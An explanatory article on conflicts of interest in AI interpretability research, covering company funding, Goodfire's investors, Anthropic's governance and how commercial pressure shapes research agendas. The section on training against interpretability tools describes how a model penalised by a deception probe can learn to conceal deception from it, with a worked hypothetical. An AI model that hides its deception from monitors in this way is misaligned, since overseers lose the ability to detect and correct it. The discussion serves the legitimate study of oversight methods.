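# Conflicts of interest in interpretability research at AI companies

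## What is a conflict of interest, and who pays for interpretability research?

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Engineers build a language model by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output is good, rather than by writing its rules by hand. Nobody can tell just by reading those numbers why the model gives one answer and not another. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of the field, aims to explain causally, step by step, how a model gets from input to output.

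Much of this work is done at companies with a financial stake in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have interpretability teams that study the models their employers sell. Goodfire, a San Francisco startup, sells tools for inspecting models. Other people may want to rely on the findings, for instance when a developer or a government decides whether a model is safe to release. Whether the employer's money affects the findings is a question about conflict of interest. Medical researchers have considered that question for longer than computer scientists have, because drug companies pay for much of the research on their own drugs.

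### A risk, whether or not anyone gives in to it

Later medical writers keep quoting the definition that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Thompson defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a professional's judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary interest. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes the definition with Thompson's own examples, which are a patient's welfare or the validity of research as the primary interest and financial gain as the secondary one. MacKenzie and Cronstein (2006), in *Conflict of Interest*, print the same definition with "is" in place of "tends to be". The difference matters because, on their wording, a conflict would exist only where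 money had already distorted somebody's judgment.

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the US Institute of Medicine's 2009 report on conflicts of interest in medicine, defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or action regarding a primary interest. A conflict therefore exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anybody.

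A medical researcher's primary interests include the integrity of research and the welfare of patients. The nearest equivalents for an interpretability researcher are a true account of what a model is doing and, where others rely on that account, the safety of the people the model affects. Secondary interests are mostly legitimate. The committee called them desirable within limits and objected only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. It gave no numerical test for "undue" and left that judgment to context. It also cited social science research suggesting that even small gifts can influence a decision, and that the person deciding may not be aware of it.

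People who are told they have a conflict of interest often take it as an insult, and the committee considered two of their replies. Some ask to be judged by their motives. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. A finding of conflict is therefore a judgment about the situation, not the person's character. Others ask to be judged by their results, regardless of their finances. The committee answered that most people who depend on a result cannot check it, and that the experts who can may do so only after the damage has occurred. Even valid research may not be accepted if secondary interests were prominent when the researchers did it.

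The second reply is probably stronger in computer science than in medicine. Repeating a clinical trial takes years, whereas an outsider with the code and a copy of the model can often rerun an interpretability experiment in days. This is possible only with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When a company keeps a model's parameters private, as Anthropic does with Claude, readers of a paper on the model's internals generally can't rerun the experiments, much as patients can't repeat a drug trial.

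The committee also distinguished conflicts of interest from two related problems that are common in AI. A conflict of obligation sets one primary interest against another. For example, a researcher at an AI company might discover how a model's safeguards work internally, and publishing the finding would both advance the science and help people disable the safeguards. This dilemma can arise even when no money is involved. A conflict of commitment concerns time and effort, as when a professor's outside work interferes with university duties.

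### Interests other than money

Financial gain is only one kind of secondary interest. The National Academies committee also listed professional advancement, recognition for personal achievement, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. MacKenzie and Cronstein add the need to compete for research funding. Academics have all of these interests. A university scientist who has spent five years developing a method has good reason to hope that it works, and a bad result would also hurt their next grant application.

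Belief in a mission is another such interest, and a strong one in AI safety. In Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company's founders describe a shared conviction that interpretability is "the most important technical problem of our generation". Someone who believes this has a stake in interpretability succeeding, even if they own no shares. Staff at non-profits often hold similar convictions, sometimes more strongly, having given up higher pay to act on them.

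The committee gave two reasons for conflict-of-interest policies to concentrate on money, without claiming that money corrupts more than ambition does. It argued that financial interests are more objective and easier to quantify, so institutions can regulate them more fairly. It also argued that medical companies exert influence mainly through financial ties, since they cannot hand out professional rewards such as scientific prizes. This second reason applies poorly to AI. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable models, can offer its researchers access to systems that nobody outside may open, and a good paper on such a system can make a researcher's reputation. A company researcher's financial and professional interests will often point in the same direction, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one influenced the research.

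None of this makes industry ties bad on balance. The same committee began by observing that ties between medicine and industry were widespread and had produced important benefits, particularly new tests and treatments.

### What interpretability researchers do

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Researchers can write the list for one word at one layer as a vector, x. Four terms describe most of what they do with x.

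A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers take to represent one concept. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers described a well-known example, a pattern in a Claude model that became strong when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. The link between a pattern and a concept is a hypothesis, which researchers support by looking at many texts that activate the pattern and some that do not.

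A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small extra network that finds candidate features without anyone saying in advance what to look for. It rebuilds x as a weighted sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is one pattern in the dictionary and each f is its strength. The dictionary may hold a hundred thousand patterns, but training penalises the SAE both for rebuilding x inaccurately and for using many patterns at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero. For a sentence about crossing the Golden Gate Bridge in fog, the few patterns with nonzero strengths might be ones that a researcher would label "bridge", "San Francisco" and "weather". A person or another AI model adds the labels afterwards. Goodfire says its staff helped pioneer the use of SAEs to find features.

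To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a concept, such as deception. The researcher then records the model's activations during, say, a thousand honest answers and a thousand deceptive ones, and fits a simple classifier to tell them apart. The most common version computes a score, w · x + b, where x is the vector of activations and the weights w and constant b are fitted to the training examples. Researchers treat a high score on a new answer as a warning that it may be deceptive.

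To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of some pattern to its activations while it runs, so that x becomes x + αd, and watches what the model does. When Anthropic turned up the bridge feature in this way, Claude began mentioning the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. Steering is a useful check on an interpretation, since a pattern that really represents a concept should affect behaviour in the expected way. It is also the part of the field that most resembles a product, because customers will pay to adjust how a model behaves.

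These methods leave many decisions to the researcher, including how large the dictionary should be, which answers count as deceptive, how many examples can fail to fit a label before it is rejected, and which simpler method to use for comparison. The National Academies committee remarked that many research decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons on several sides. A secondary interest can influence such decisions without anyone doing anything improper.

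### Four kinds of employer

Frontier developers do much of the interpretability research, and they differ more in ownership than in research. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, and has no venture investors or funding rounds. Alphabet funds DeepMind's research from group revenue, most of which comes from advertising. OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit foundation, with Microsoft as a major shareholder.

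Anthropic was a private company for its first five years, until its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the ticker ANT. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company priced its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including employee options and similar claims. The sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record.

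Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC invested a further $26 billion in a private placement alongside the listing. Several of these companies make or supply the computing hardware Anthropic depends on. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright and also owns a large stake in Anthropic, so a single shareholder has a financial interest in two of the best-known interpretability teams, which might otherwise look like independent checks on each other.

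Voting power at Anthropic is not proportional to share ownership. Its seven co-founders together hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most questions. One of them is Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability who built up Anthropic's work in the field. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, states that strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting stock. A partner with a large stake, such as Amazon, therefore has a great deal to gain from Anthropic's success but much less formal say in what its researchers study.

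Specialist companies, whose main business is interpretability, are a newer kind of employer. The leading example, Goodfire, belongs to its founders, employees and investors, and nearly everything publicly known about its funding concerns venture capital. It has hired largely from the other kinds of employer. Goodfire's team list includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with professors on leave, who belong to two kinds of employer at once.

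Transluce, a research laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems, is a non-profit, which means it has no owners who can take its surplus as profit. Non-profits get their money mainly from donations and grants, and the donors can have commercial interests. The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among the backers of Anthropic's first funding round. Both men are also among the largest donors to AI safety research. A non-profit with a grant from either of them has no shares in Anthropic and no financial reason to flatter it, but some of its funding comes from an early Anthropic investor.

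Universities pay their interpretability researchers from general budgets and from grants, which come from government agencies, foundations and sometimes AI companies. A professor's salary does not rise with an AI company's stock price. Academics face the pressures that MacKenzie and Cronstein describe, which are to gain recognition, promotion and funding. Those who consult for an AI company, take its research gifts or hope to work there face other pressures as well.

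### How venture capital works, with Goodfire as the example

A venture capital firm collects money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy people and buys shares in young companies. These companies rarely pay dividends, so the firm earns its return when it can sell the shares, usually because a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. The firm's backers expect their money back after about a decade. A startup that only did good research and covered its costs would disappoint such an investor.

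Goodfire has announced three funding rounds. In a funding round, a company raises cash by selling new shares, and the price of those shares implies a value for the whole company.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Some of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures |
| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing |
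| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth, Eric Schmidt |

*Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) is the company's announcement of its first funding round, in which it promised developers tools for debugging AI systems. Its three rounds total $207 million, and the last valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. If that valuation includes the new cash, as is usual, investors in the round paid $150 million for 12% of the company. To triple their money, they need Goodfire to reach a valuation of at least $3.75 billion, or more if it issues further shares in the meantime. Goodfire can get there by selling a lot of its product or by attracting a rich buyer, and OpenAI has reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Either way, the company's worth depends on people believing that interpretability is useful in practice,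 and its own researchers help produce the evidence on that question.

This is a clear conflict of interest by the 2009 definition, but it does not show whether any Goodfire result is wrong. The money also paid for research that might not have happened otherwise. Goodfire says in its Series B announcement that it continues to invest in foundational work, and a university group would have great difficulty raising $207 million in two years for comparable work.

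### Who has a stake in both Goodfire and a frontier developer

Anthropic is the clearest case because it is a frontier developer that owns part of a specialist company, Goodfire. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning black-box networks into systems that people can understand and steer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* cites a report by the technology publication The Information that the investment was Anthropic's first in another startup. The Chinese news site IT之家, citing a later report by The Information, puts Anthropic's investment at $1 million.

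Anthropic's reported $1 million investment in Goodfire bought a small stake. Goodfire had just raised $50 million, so it must have been worth more than that, and $1 million can have bought at most 2% of the company and probably much less. The Series B will have diluted that stake. The financial return hardly matters to Anthropic, which held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. The relationship may matter more to Goodfire, which could quote the head of a leading developer in its funding announcement. Descriptions of Goodfire as "Anthropic-backed" are accurate, but they suggest a larger holding than the reported sum could have bought.

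The shared venture investors have larger sums at stake. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, took part in Goodfire's Series B, and The New Indian Express reports that he put tens of millions of dollars into Anthropic's first round in 2021. Three of Goodfire's venture firms, Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures and Salesforce Ventures, also invested in Anthropic's $3.5 billion round in March 2025, which Lightspeed led. Unless they have since sold their shares, all three stand to gain from the success of both companies. Lightspeed and Menlo have between them led two of Goodfire's three rounds.

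If Goodfire's researchers discovered something damaging about a Claude model, the finding could hurt some of Goodfire's most important shareholders, whose stakes in Anthropic might well be worth more than their stakes in Goodfire. There is no public evidence that any of these investors has ever tried to influence Goodfire's research, and most venture investors do not read drafts of technical papers. But they often sit on boards, which choose chief executives and approve budgets. Goodfire's investors also have a reason to want its research to be impartial, since the company would lose much of its value if customers came to think that it went easy on Anthropic.

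### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire are all public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also commit them to some public good. Unlike a non-profit, a public benefit corporation has shareholders, may pay dividends and can list on a stock exchange. The eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are both listed.

Anthropic explains in its prospectus that Delaware law requires it to balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the best interests of those whom its conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its charter. That benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law also requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted this benefit.

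The law does not specify how much weight a company must give each of the interests it balances or how it should measure its success, and it does not require an outside auditor. It also does not require an AI company to do interpretability research, publish its findings or shield its researchers from commercial managers. Legal scholars and others told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Boston 25 News). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". In its prospectus, Anthropic cautions investors: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (quoted in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

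The status does matter when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, his offer was so far above their advisers' estimates that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other considerations. This could be the most important feature of the legal form for Goodfire, whose investors expect an eventual sale or listing. It allows the board to reject a high bid from a frontier developer for the sake of the public benefit, but does not require the board to do so.

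Anthropic has added a safeguard that the law does not require, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect directors through a special share. The Tech Portal reports that they elect four of the seven directors. The Associated Press, in Boston 25 News, reports that they elect only three on their own. For the seventh director, who may hold the deciding vote, they need the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust can therefore make it harder for ordinary shareholders to push the company towards profit, but it is a much weaker check on the founders and plays no part in daily decisions such as which research papers to release.

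On the day of the listing, Amodei promised continued investment in interpretability and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Public benefit status legally allows Anthropic's board to keep that promise even when it costs money. If the board did not keep it, Delaware law would let only stockholders, not the people the public benefit is meant to serve, sue over how the board had balanced profit against that benefit. At a listed company, those stockholders would need to hold either 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million.

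## Does commercial pressure change which questions are studied?

A company can change what a field studies without changing any researcher's mind, by hiring and funding people whose methods already suit it. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this industrial selection. Its main example is a class of heart drugs that killed many of the people who took them.

### How funders can shift a field without corrupting anyone

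In the late 1970s cardiologists believed that irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, set off most heart attacks, so suppressing arrhythmias with a drug might prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that such drugs could also make arrhythmias worse. His group tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful and measured only whether a drug steadied the heartbeat, which took days or weeks.

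Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept their funding published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, even scientists without industry money were using the quick measure. A large randomised trial published in 1989 showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. Estimates of the number of people they killed start in the tens of thousands.

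Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed his views. The companies had picked him because of those views, and their money then made him more productive and influential than his rivals.

Company funding can shift interpretability research toward commercially useful tools even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose two kinds of research each produce 20 papers a year, one studying how models work in general and the other building tools that companies can use. If companies fund the second kind and double its output to 40 papers, its share of the field rises from 50% to 67% (40 of 60), even though the first group still publishes 20. If new students join groups in proportion to output, two-thirds of them will learn the second approach.

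Holman and Bruner tested the idea in a simulation of 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, A and B. A is really the better one, with a success rate of 50% against 45%. Each researcher has slightly different methods, which can make either treatment look better or worse than it is. They run trials of whichever treatment they currently believe in, share the data with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Now and then one of them leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of a remaining researcher. The chance of copying researcher k is

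E_k / (total trials run by all the remaining researchers),

where E_k is the number of trials that k runs in each round. Industry sells B, and it pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods exaggerate B's success rate by more than a set amount, such as three percentage points.

Even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on A, and more funding made it less likely still. Being paid did not affect the simulated researchers, so unconscious bias cannot explain the result. The effect disappeared when everyone used identical methods, because industry had no reason to favour one researcher over another.

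Independent money did not necessarily help. In one version of the simulation, a public agency funded every researcher above a certain level of output, including output that industry had paid for, and this made the community less accurate. In the illustration, suppose a foundation funds 15 more papers for any group that already has more than 30. The tool builders now publish 55 papers to the other group's 20, or 73% of the total. The agency did better in the simulation when it ignored industry-funded work when deciding whom to support.

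One objection is that the simulated companies, unlike any real company, know in advance which researchers' methods favour them. In later simulations, the company had to learn this by trial and error and could still mislead the community.

Interpretability meets the conditions for industrial selection fairly well. Researchers disagree about methods, they gain influence by publishing, and a few companies control much of the money and nearly all access to the best models. The field is also small. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, guesses in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that fewer than 150 people work on it full time. If he is right, a company that hires 15 of them employs more than a tenth of the field.

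The careers of some researchers fit the pattern too. Chris Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team before he helped start Goodfire. Neither man took up the subject to serve his current company. Any commercial influence on the field through people like them has come from giving them more resources, rather than from changing their interests.

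The heart drug case differs from interpretability because cardiologists reached a false conclusion. If interpretability researchers build more tools and study fewer basic questions, they may be neglecting something, but that does not make their findings wrong. The harm depends on whether the neglected questions turn out to matter.

### The commercial case for interpretability

Company leaders openly want interpretability to make money. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues mostly from safety. He wants something like a brain scan for AI that would reliably find faults, such as a tendency to deceive, before models become too powerful, and he set his company the goal of being able to detect most model problems by 2027. But he also describes a market among banks and other cautious customers, who avoid AI in some settings because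 they cannot limit its mistakes. The law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, so they cannot legally use an unexplainable model, however accurate.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that pay a premium for explanations. He told competitors who disliked this prospect to invest more in interpretability themselves. He was using commercial rivalry to get other companies to fund something he considers a safety priority. If it works, the profit motive will have increased the amount of interpretability research.

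Commercial pressure favours some questions over others. A lender needs to know why a model rejected a particular applicant, but has much less reason to pay for research on whether a future model might conceal its goals. Amodei's essay gives concealed goals far more space than lending. Anthropic can fund research on them from its other revenue, but the lender's payments alone would not support it.

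Anthropic appears to fund some research with no obvious buyer. In an interview on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, the Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen says his team's mandate is basically to understand how the models work. He compares the work to studying a mouse, where researchers switch off one part and see what stops working. One of his examples is that models often settle on words well before they produce them. Ameisen is an employee describing his own team, so this is weak evidence about how managers allocate money, but it suggests that a commercial employer can support research driven by curiosity, at least while it has plenty of money.

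Universities also favor some research questions over others. Amodei complains of "cultural resistance" to mechanistic interpretability among academics. He also mentions reports, which he doesn't claim to have confirmed, that a major machine learning conference rejected a popular workshop on the subject on flimsy grounds. If academics do resist the subject, company funding may be correcting that bias as well as introducing its own.

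### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire depends on interpretability for its revenue, so its products are a good guide to what customers will pay for. In an August 2024 press release, *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box* (Business Wire), the company promised developers debugging tools and a way to edit models, with less need for expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. An investor at Lightspeed called Goodfire's tools a "fundamental primitive in AI development", meaning a basic component that other developers would build on.

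Goodfire's first major platform was Ember. According to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Ember gives users direct, programmable access to a model's internals so that they can study the model, shape its behaviour and improve its performance. It is mainly a product for finding features and steering with them. Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers who want to study the removed features have to apply to the company. These restrictions are a sensible precaution for a public product, but they also let a commercial supplier decide who may use its platform to study the features that matter most for safety.

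By February 2026 Goodfire was describing its platform as a "model design environment" for changing how models behave, monitoring them in use and making scientific discoveries. A later product, Silico, does machine learning research itself. Silico costs $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

Goodfire's work for the Japanese technology company Rakuten shows how a customer can set a research question. Rakuten wanted to remove personal information from messages to its AI agent before processing them any further. Goodfire therefore asked which detector would miss the least personal information in English and Japanese while being cheap enough to run on every message. Without a customer, a researcher might have asked how a model represents a person's name.

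Such constraints can improve research. Goodfire loses a customer if its method fails on real messages, whereas an academic's method may only have to work on the examples in a paper. But customers can enforce this standard only for faults they can notice. Rakuten can check whether a filter missed a phone number, while no customer could easily check whether a tool missed a model's hidden goal.

Goodfire's biomedical partnerships have widened the field's range of questions. The company works with the Arc Institute, a research organisation whose Evo 2 model learned from DNA sequences, and Ho reports that his staff could identify a species' place on the tree of life from Evo 2's activations. Its other partners include the Mayo Clinic and Prima Mente, which built a model of epigenetic data, which records the chemical marks that affect how genes behave. Goodfire says it studied Prima Mente's model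 and found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. The company calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

Ho gives both a scientific and a commercial reason for interpreting biological models. Biologists often know the right answer independently, so they can check whether an interpretation is correct. This is much harder with a language model because nobody has a trusted list of the concepts it uses. A company looking for customers among hospitals and drug developers could choose the same projects for either reason.

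Goodfire still publishes basic research. In autumn 2026 its researcher Nick Cammarata argued that individual neurons in large language models are far easier to interpret than the field had believed. He had praised Goodfire in its 2024 press release, when he was an outside expert formerly at OpenAI. His preliminary audits of one open-weight model suggested that about 90% of its neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but says that the excitement around it became excessive.

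If Cammarata is right, his result is good news for Goodfire, which sells access to the inside of models. But it also weakens the original argument for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which was based on the assumption that individual neurons mostly represent a mix of unrelated concepts. Goodfire therefore published a finding that undercuts some of its own earlier work on SAEs.

### The dispute over training on interpretability

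Goodfire attracted its strongest criticism in 2026, when it promoted using interpretability to decide what a model learns. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that the company announced this "intentional design" as a new core part of its research along with its $150 million funding round. McGrath explains the plan in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published on 5 February.

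Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. McGrath wants to control learning while it happens. His example is a set of solutions to mathematics problems written in the style of a pirate. A model trained on them gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate, and the developer wants only the improvement in mathematics.

To separate them, Goodfire estimates how much each text would strengthen each feature. At every word, training produces a gradient, g, which indicates how the model's activations should change to fit the text better. For a feature with pattern d and strength f, the estimate is the average over all the words of

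f × (d · g).

An AI model labels the features, so the developer can see that training on a text would strengthen "arithmetic" and "pirate speech", and incidental features such as encouraging language. The developer then sets the training program to keep some of these effects and discard others. Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns to represent pirate speech in another way. McGrath writes that better algorithms exist and names several that influenced Goodfire, but he does not describe the company's own.

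The company's main demonstration used a different technique, called "features as rewards", to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers train a probe to recognise hallucinations from a model's activations.
2. They make a copy of the model and freeze it, so that it never changes.
3. The original model writes answers, the frozen copy reads them, and the probe scores the copy's activations.
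4. A reinforcement learning program uses the scores as rewards and adjusts the original model to produce answers that score better.

Goodfire says that it halved one language model's hallucinations by training it with interpretability in this way.

Critics call training against an interpretability tool "the most forbidden technique". Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model more honest, or by changing how the model represents deception so that the probe no longer detects it. The penalty falls either way, so training will tend towards whichever change is easier.

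In a hypothetical test, a model gives 100 deceptive answers and the probe catches 90. After training, the model gives 50 and the probe catches 5. Deception has only halved, and the number of undetected deceptive answers has risen from 10 to 45, but the developers see warnings fall by 94% and conclude that they have nearly solved the problem.

Amodei had warned about this ten months earlier, in a footnote to his essay. He compared interpretability to the hidden test set that engineers use to check a model after training. Training on an interpretability tool makes it less useful as a check, much as training on the test set would. He advised developers to be "very hesitant" to train production models on what such tools detect. Anthropic already held a small stake in Goodfire when Goodfire announced intentional design, so at least in this case the stake did not stop Goodfire from taking up a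 practice that Anthropic's chief executive had advised against.

McGrath agrees that careless versions of the technique fail as the critics describe. His main reply is that the probe reads a frozen copy of the model. Training cannot alter the copy's activations, so the model being trained can affect its score only through the text it writes. McGrath reports that the method held up over billions of tokens (words or word fragments) of training. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the newly trained model's activations, which surprised him.

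McGrath also proposes keeping some tools for training and others for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while testing tools can be slow and thorough because a developer only needs to run them once before release. He acknowledges that tools relying on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts may miss the same problems. He calls all the potential solutions "currently hypothetical" and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

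Critics have not generally accepted this. They argue that selecting parts of the gradient would require a developer to identify and correctly interpret every relevant part, since training will otherwise push the unwanted behaviour into the parts that nobody understands. One compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Others think that some safe version probably exists. They point to human compassion as a loose precedent, because people feel good or bad based on what they believe about a distant friend, and this internal reward does not usually wear away their compassion over a lifetime. Even some of them doubt that Goodfire has found the right design.

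The hallucination result is evidence against the claim that such training always ruins a probe, but it is much weaker evidence about deception. Researchers can usually check a factual claim against a reference source, so they can tell whether hallucinations have really become rarer. They have no comparable way to check for well-concealed deception, which is the main reason for wanting a probe. Even with the frozen copy, a model can still learn to write false answers that the copy rates as reliable.

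A non-profit using the same technique would run the same technical risk as Goodfire, but money affects how much testing is likely to happen before people use it and who bears the harm if it goes wrong. A customer gets a more accurate chatbot immediately, and Goodfire gets paid. If the technique also made a powerful model's deception harder to detect, much of the harm would fall on people who had bought nothing. Goodfire and its customers therefore have too little incentive to take that harm into account, as with a factory and its customers when the factory pollutes a river.

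McGrath says intentional design has a scientific attraction, which is that it gives interpretability researchers a clear measure of progress. They can check whether their tools make training produce the desired results. The heart researchers' quick measure had a similar appeal. The comparison is limited, because fewer hallucinations are a real benefit, whereas a steadier heartbeat turned out to be a bad guide to survival. But in both cases researchers can get results much sooner than they can answer the safety question, which the measure leaves open.

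People outside the company disagree about how important this training is to Goodfire's business. Some consider it central to the sales pitch, and the company titled its own PR Newswire release *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models*. Others point out that Goodfire's publicly known customer work has mostly been on other things. Goodfire wrote in February 2026 that it was only "beginning to invest more energy" in training. The timing of the announcement does not show that investors asked for the training, and the company had been promising to edit models since its first funding round.

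### Is interpretability popular because it is useful to AI companies?

Some people in AI safety are suspicious of interpretability as a whole and compare it to the moon landings. NASA received more than 4% of the US federal budget at its peak in the 1960s, partly because Moon rockets and long-range missiles use much of the same technology. The engineers could still sincerely believe that they were working for science. On this analogy, AI companies support interpretability partly because a better understanding of models helps to build more capable ones, and the funding draws idealistic researchers into work that speeds up the technology they fear.

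The analogy is plausible as a point about motives, since a researcher's sincerity is little evidence of why an employer funds the work. But it doesn't show that interpretability has been worth its cost to companies. Some safety researchers accept that commercial incentives shape much of companies' safety work but doubt that they explain interpretability research. Studying a large model's internals is expensive, and engineers often have simpler ways to improve its performance. One of these researchers guessed, partly from personal experience, that less than half of the safety work AI companies do to prevent an AI takeover is funded for its direct commercial value.

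Companies could have other selfish reasons to pay for interpretability research. A respected safety team reassures employees, attracts recruits and may reduce the burden of regulation. Interpretability work also teaches skills that lead to well-paid engineering jobs, although it may attract people who already like engineering. A company that wants better products would probably favour cheap, practical tools, while one that mainly wants a good reputation would probably favour striking discoveries that it can publish, whether or not they improve anything.

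### When safety and commerce recommend the same research

Commercial motives are hard to separate from scientific and safety motives in Google DeepMind's case. In December 2025 its interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced a "pragmatic" agenda. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would start from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try simple methods before complicated ones, and measure its progress on concrete tasks. The reasons it gave were safety and the disappointing returns from more ambitious work, including its own negative results on sparse autoencoders.

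Researchers had good scientific reasons to shift away from feature maps. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how early optimism about the maps faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to text with no religious content. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. A university group with no commercial interests could have made the same decision based on these results.

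*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers used the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to develop probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. The researchers got the best accuracy for a small amount of computation by pairing probes with a second language model prompted to judge the request. Google has since put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. This helps protect people from cyberattacks, but it also helps Google sell Gemini at a reasonable cost and avoid a scandal, so a product manager would probably have welcomed the research too.

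Here the commercial and safety interests align, so the choice of project doesn't show which mattered more. Projects where the two diverge would be more informative, such as research that might show a company's main product to be unsafe in a way that no customer has noticed and that would be expensive to fix. If a team regularly took on such projects, it would be reasonable to conclude that commercial pressure was not controlling its agenda. If a team published no such projects, that would be harder to interpret, because it might have done some without publishing them.

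### What counts of research topics can show

Counting papers is the most direct way to look for neglected questions. In 2024, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed safety research published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the 80 relevant papers they found into nine approaches, including mechanistic interpretability. They also considered whether each approach would improve a company's products, help its reputation or reduce its regulatory burden.

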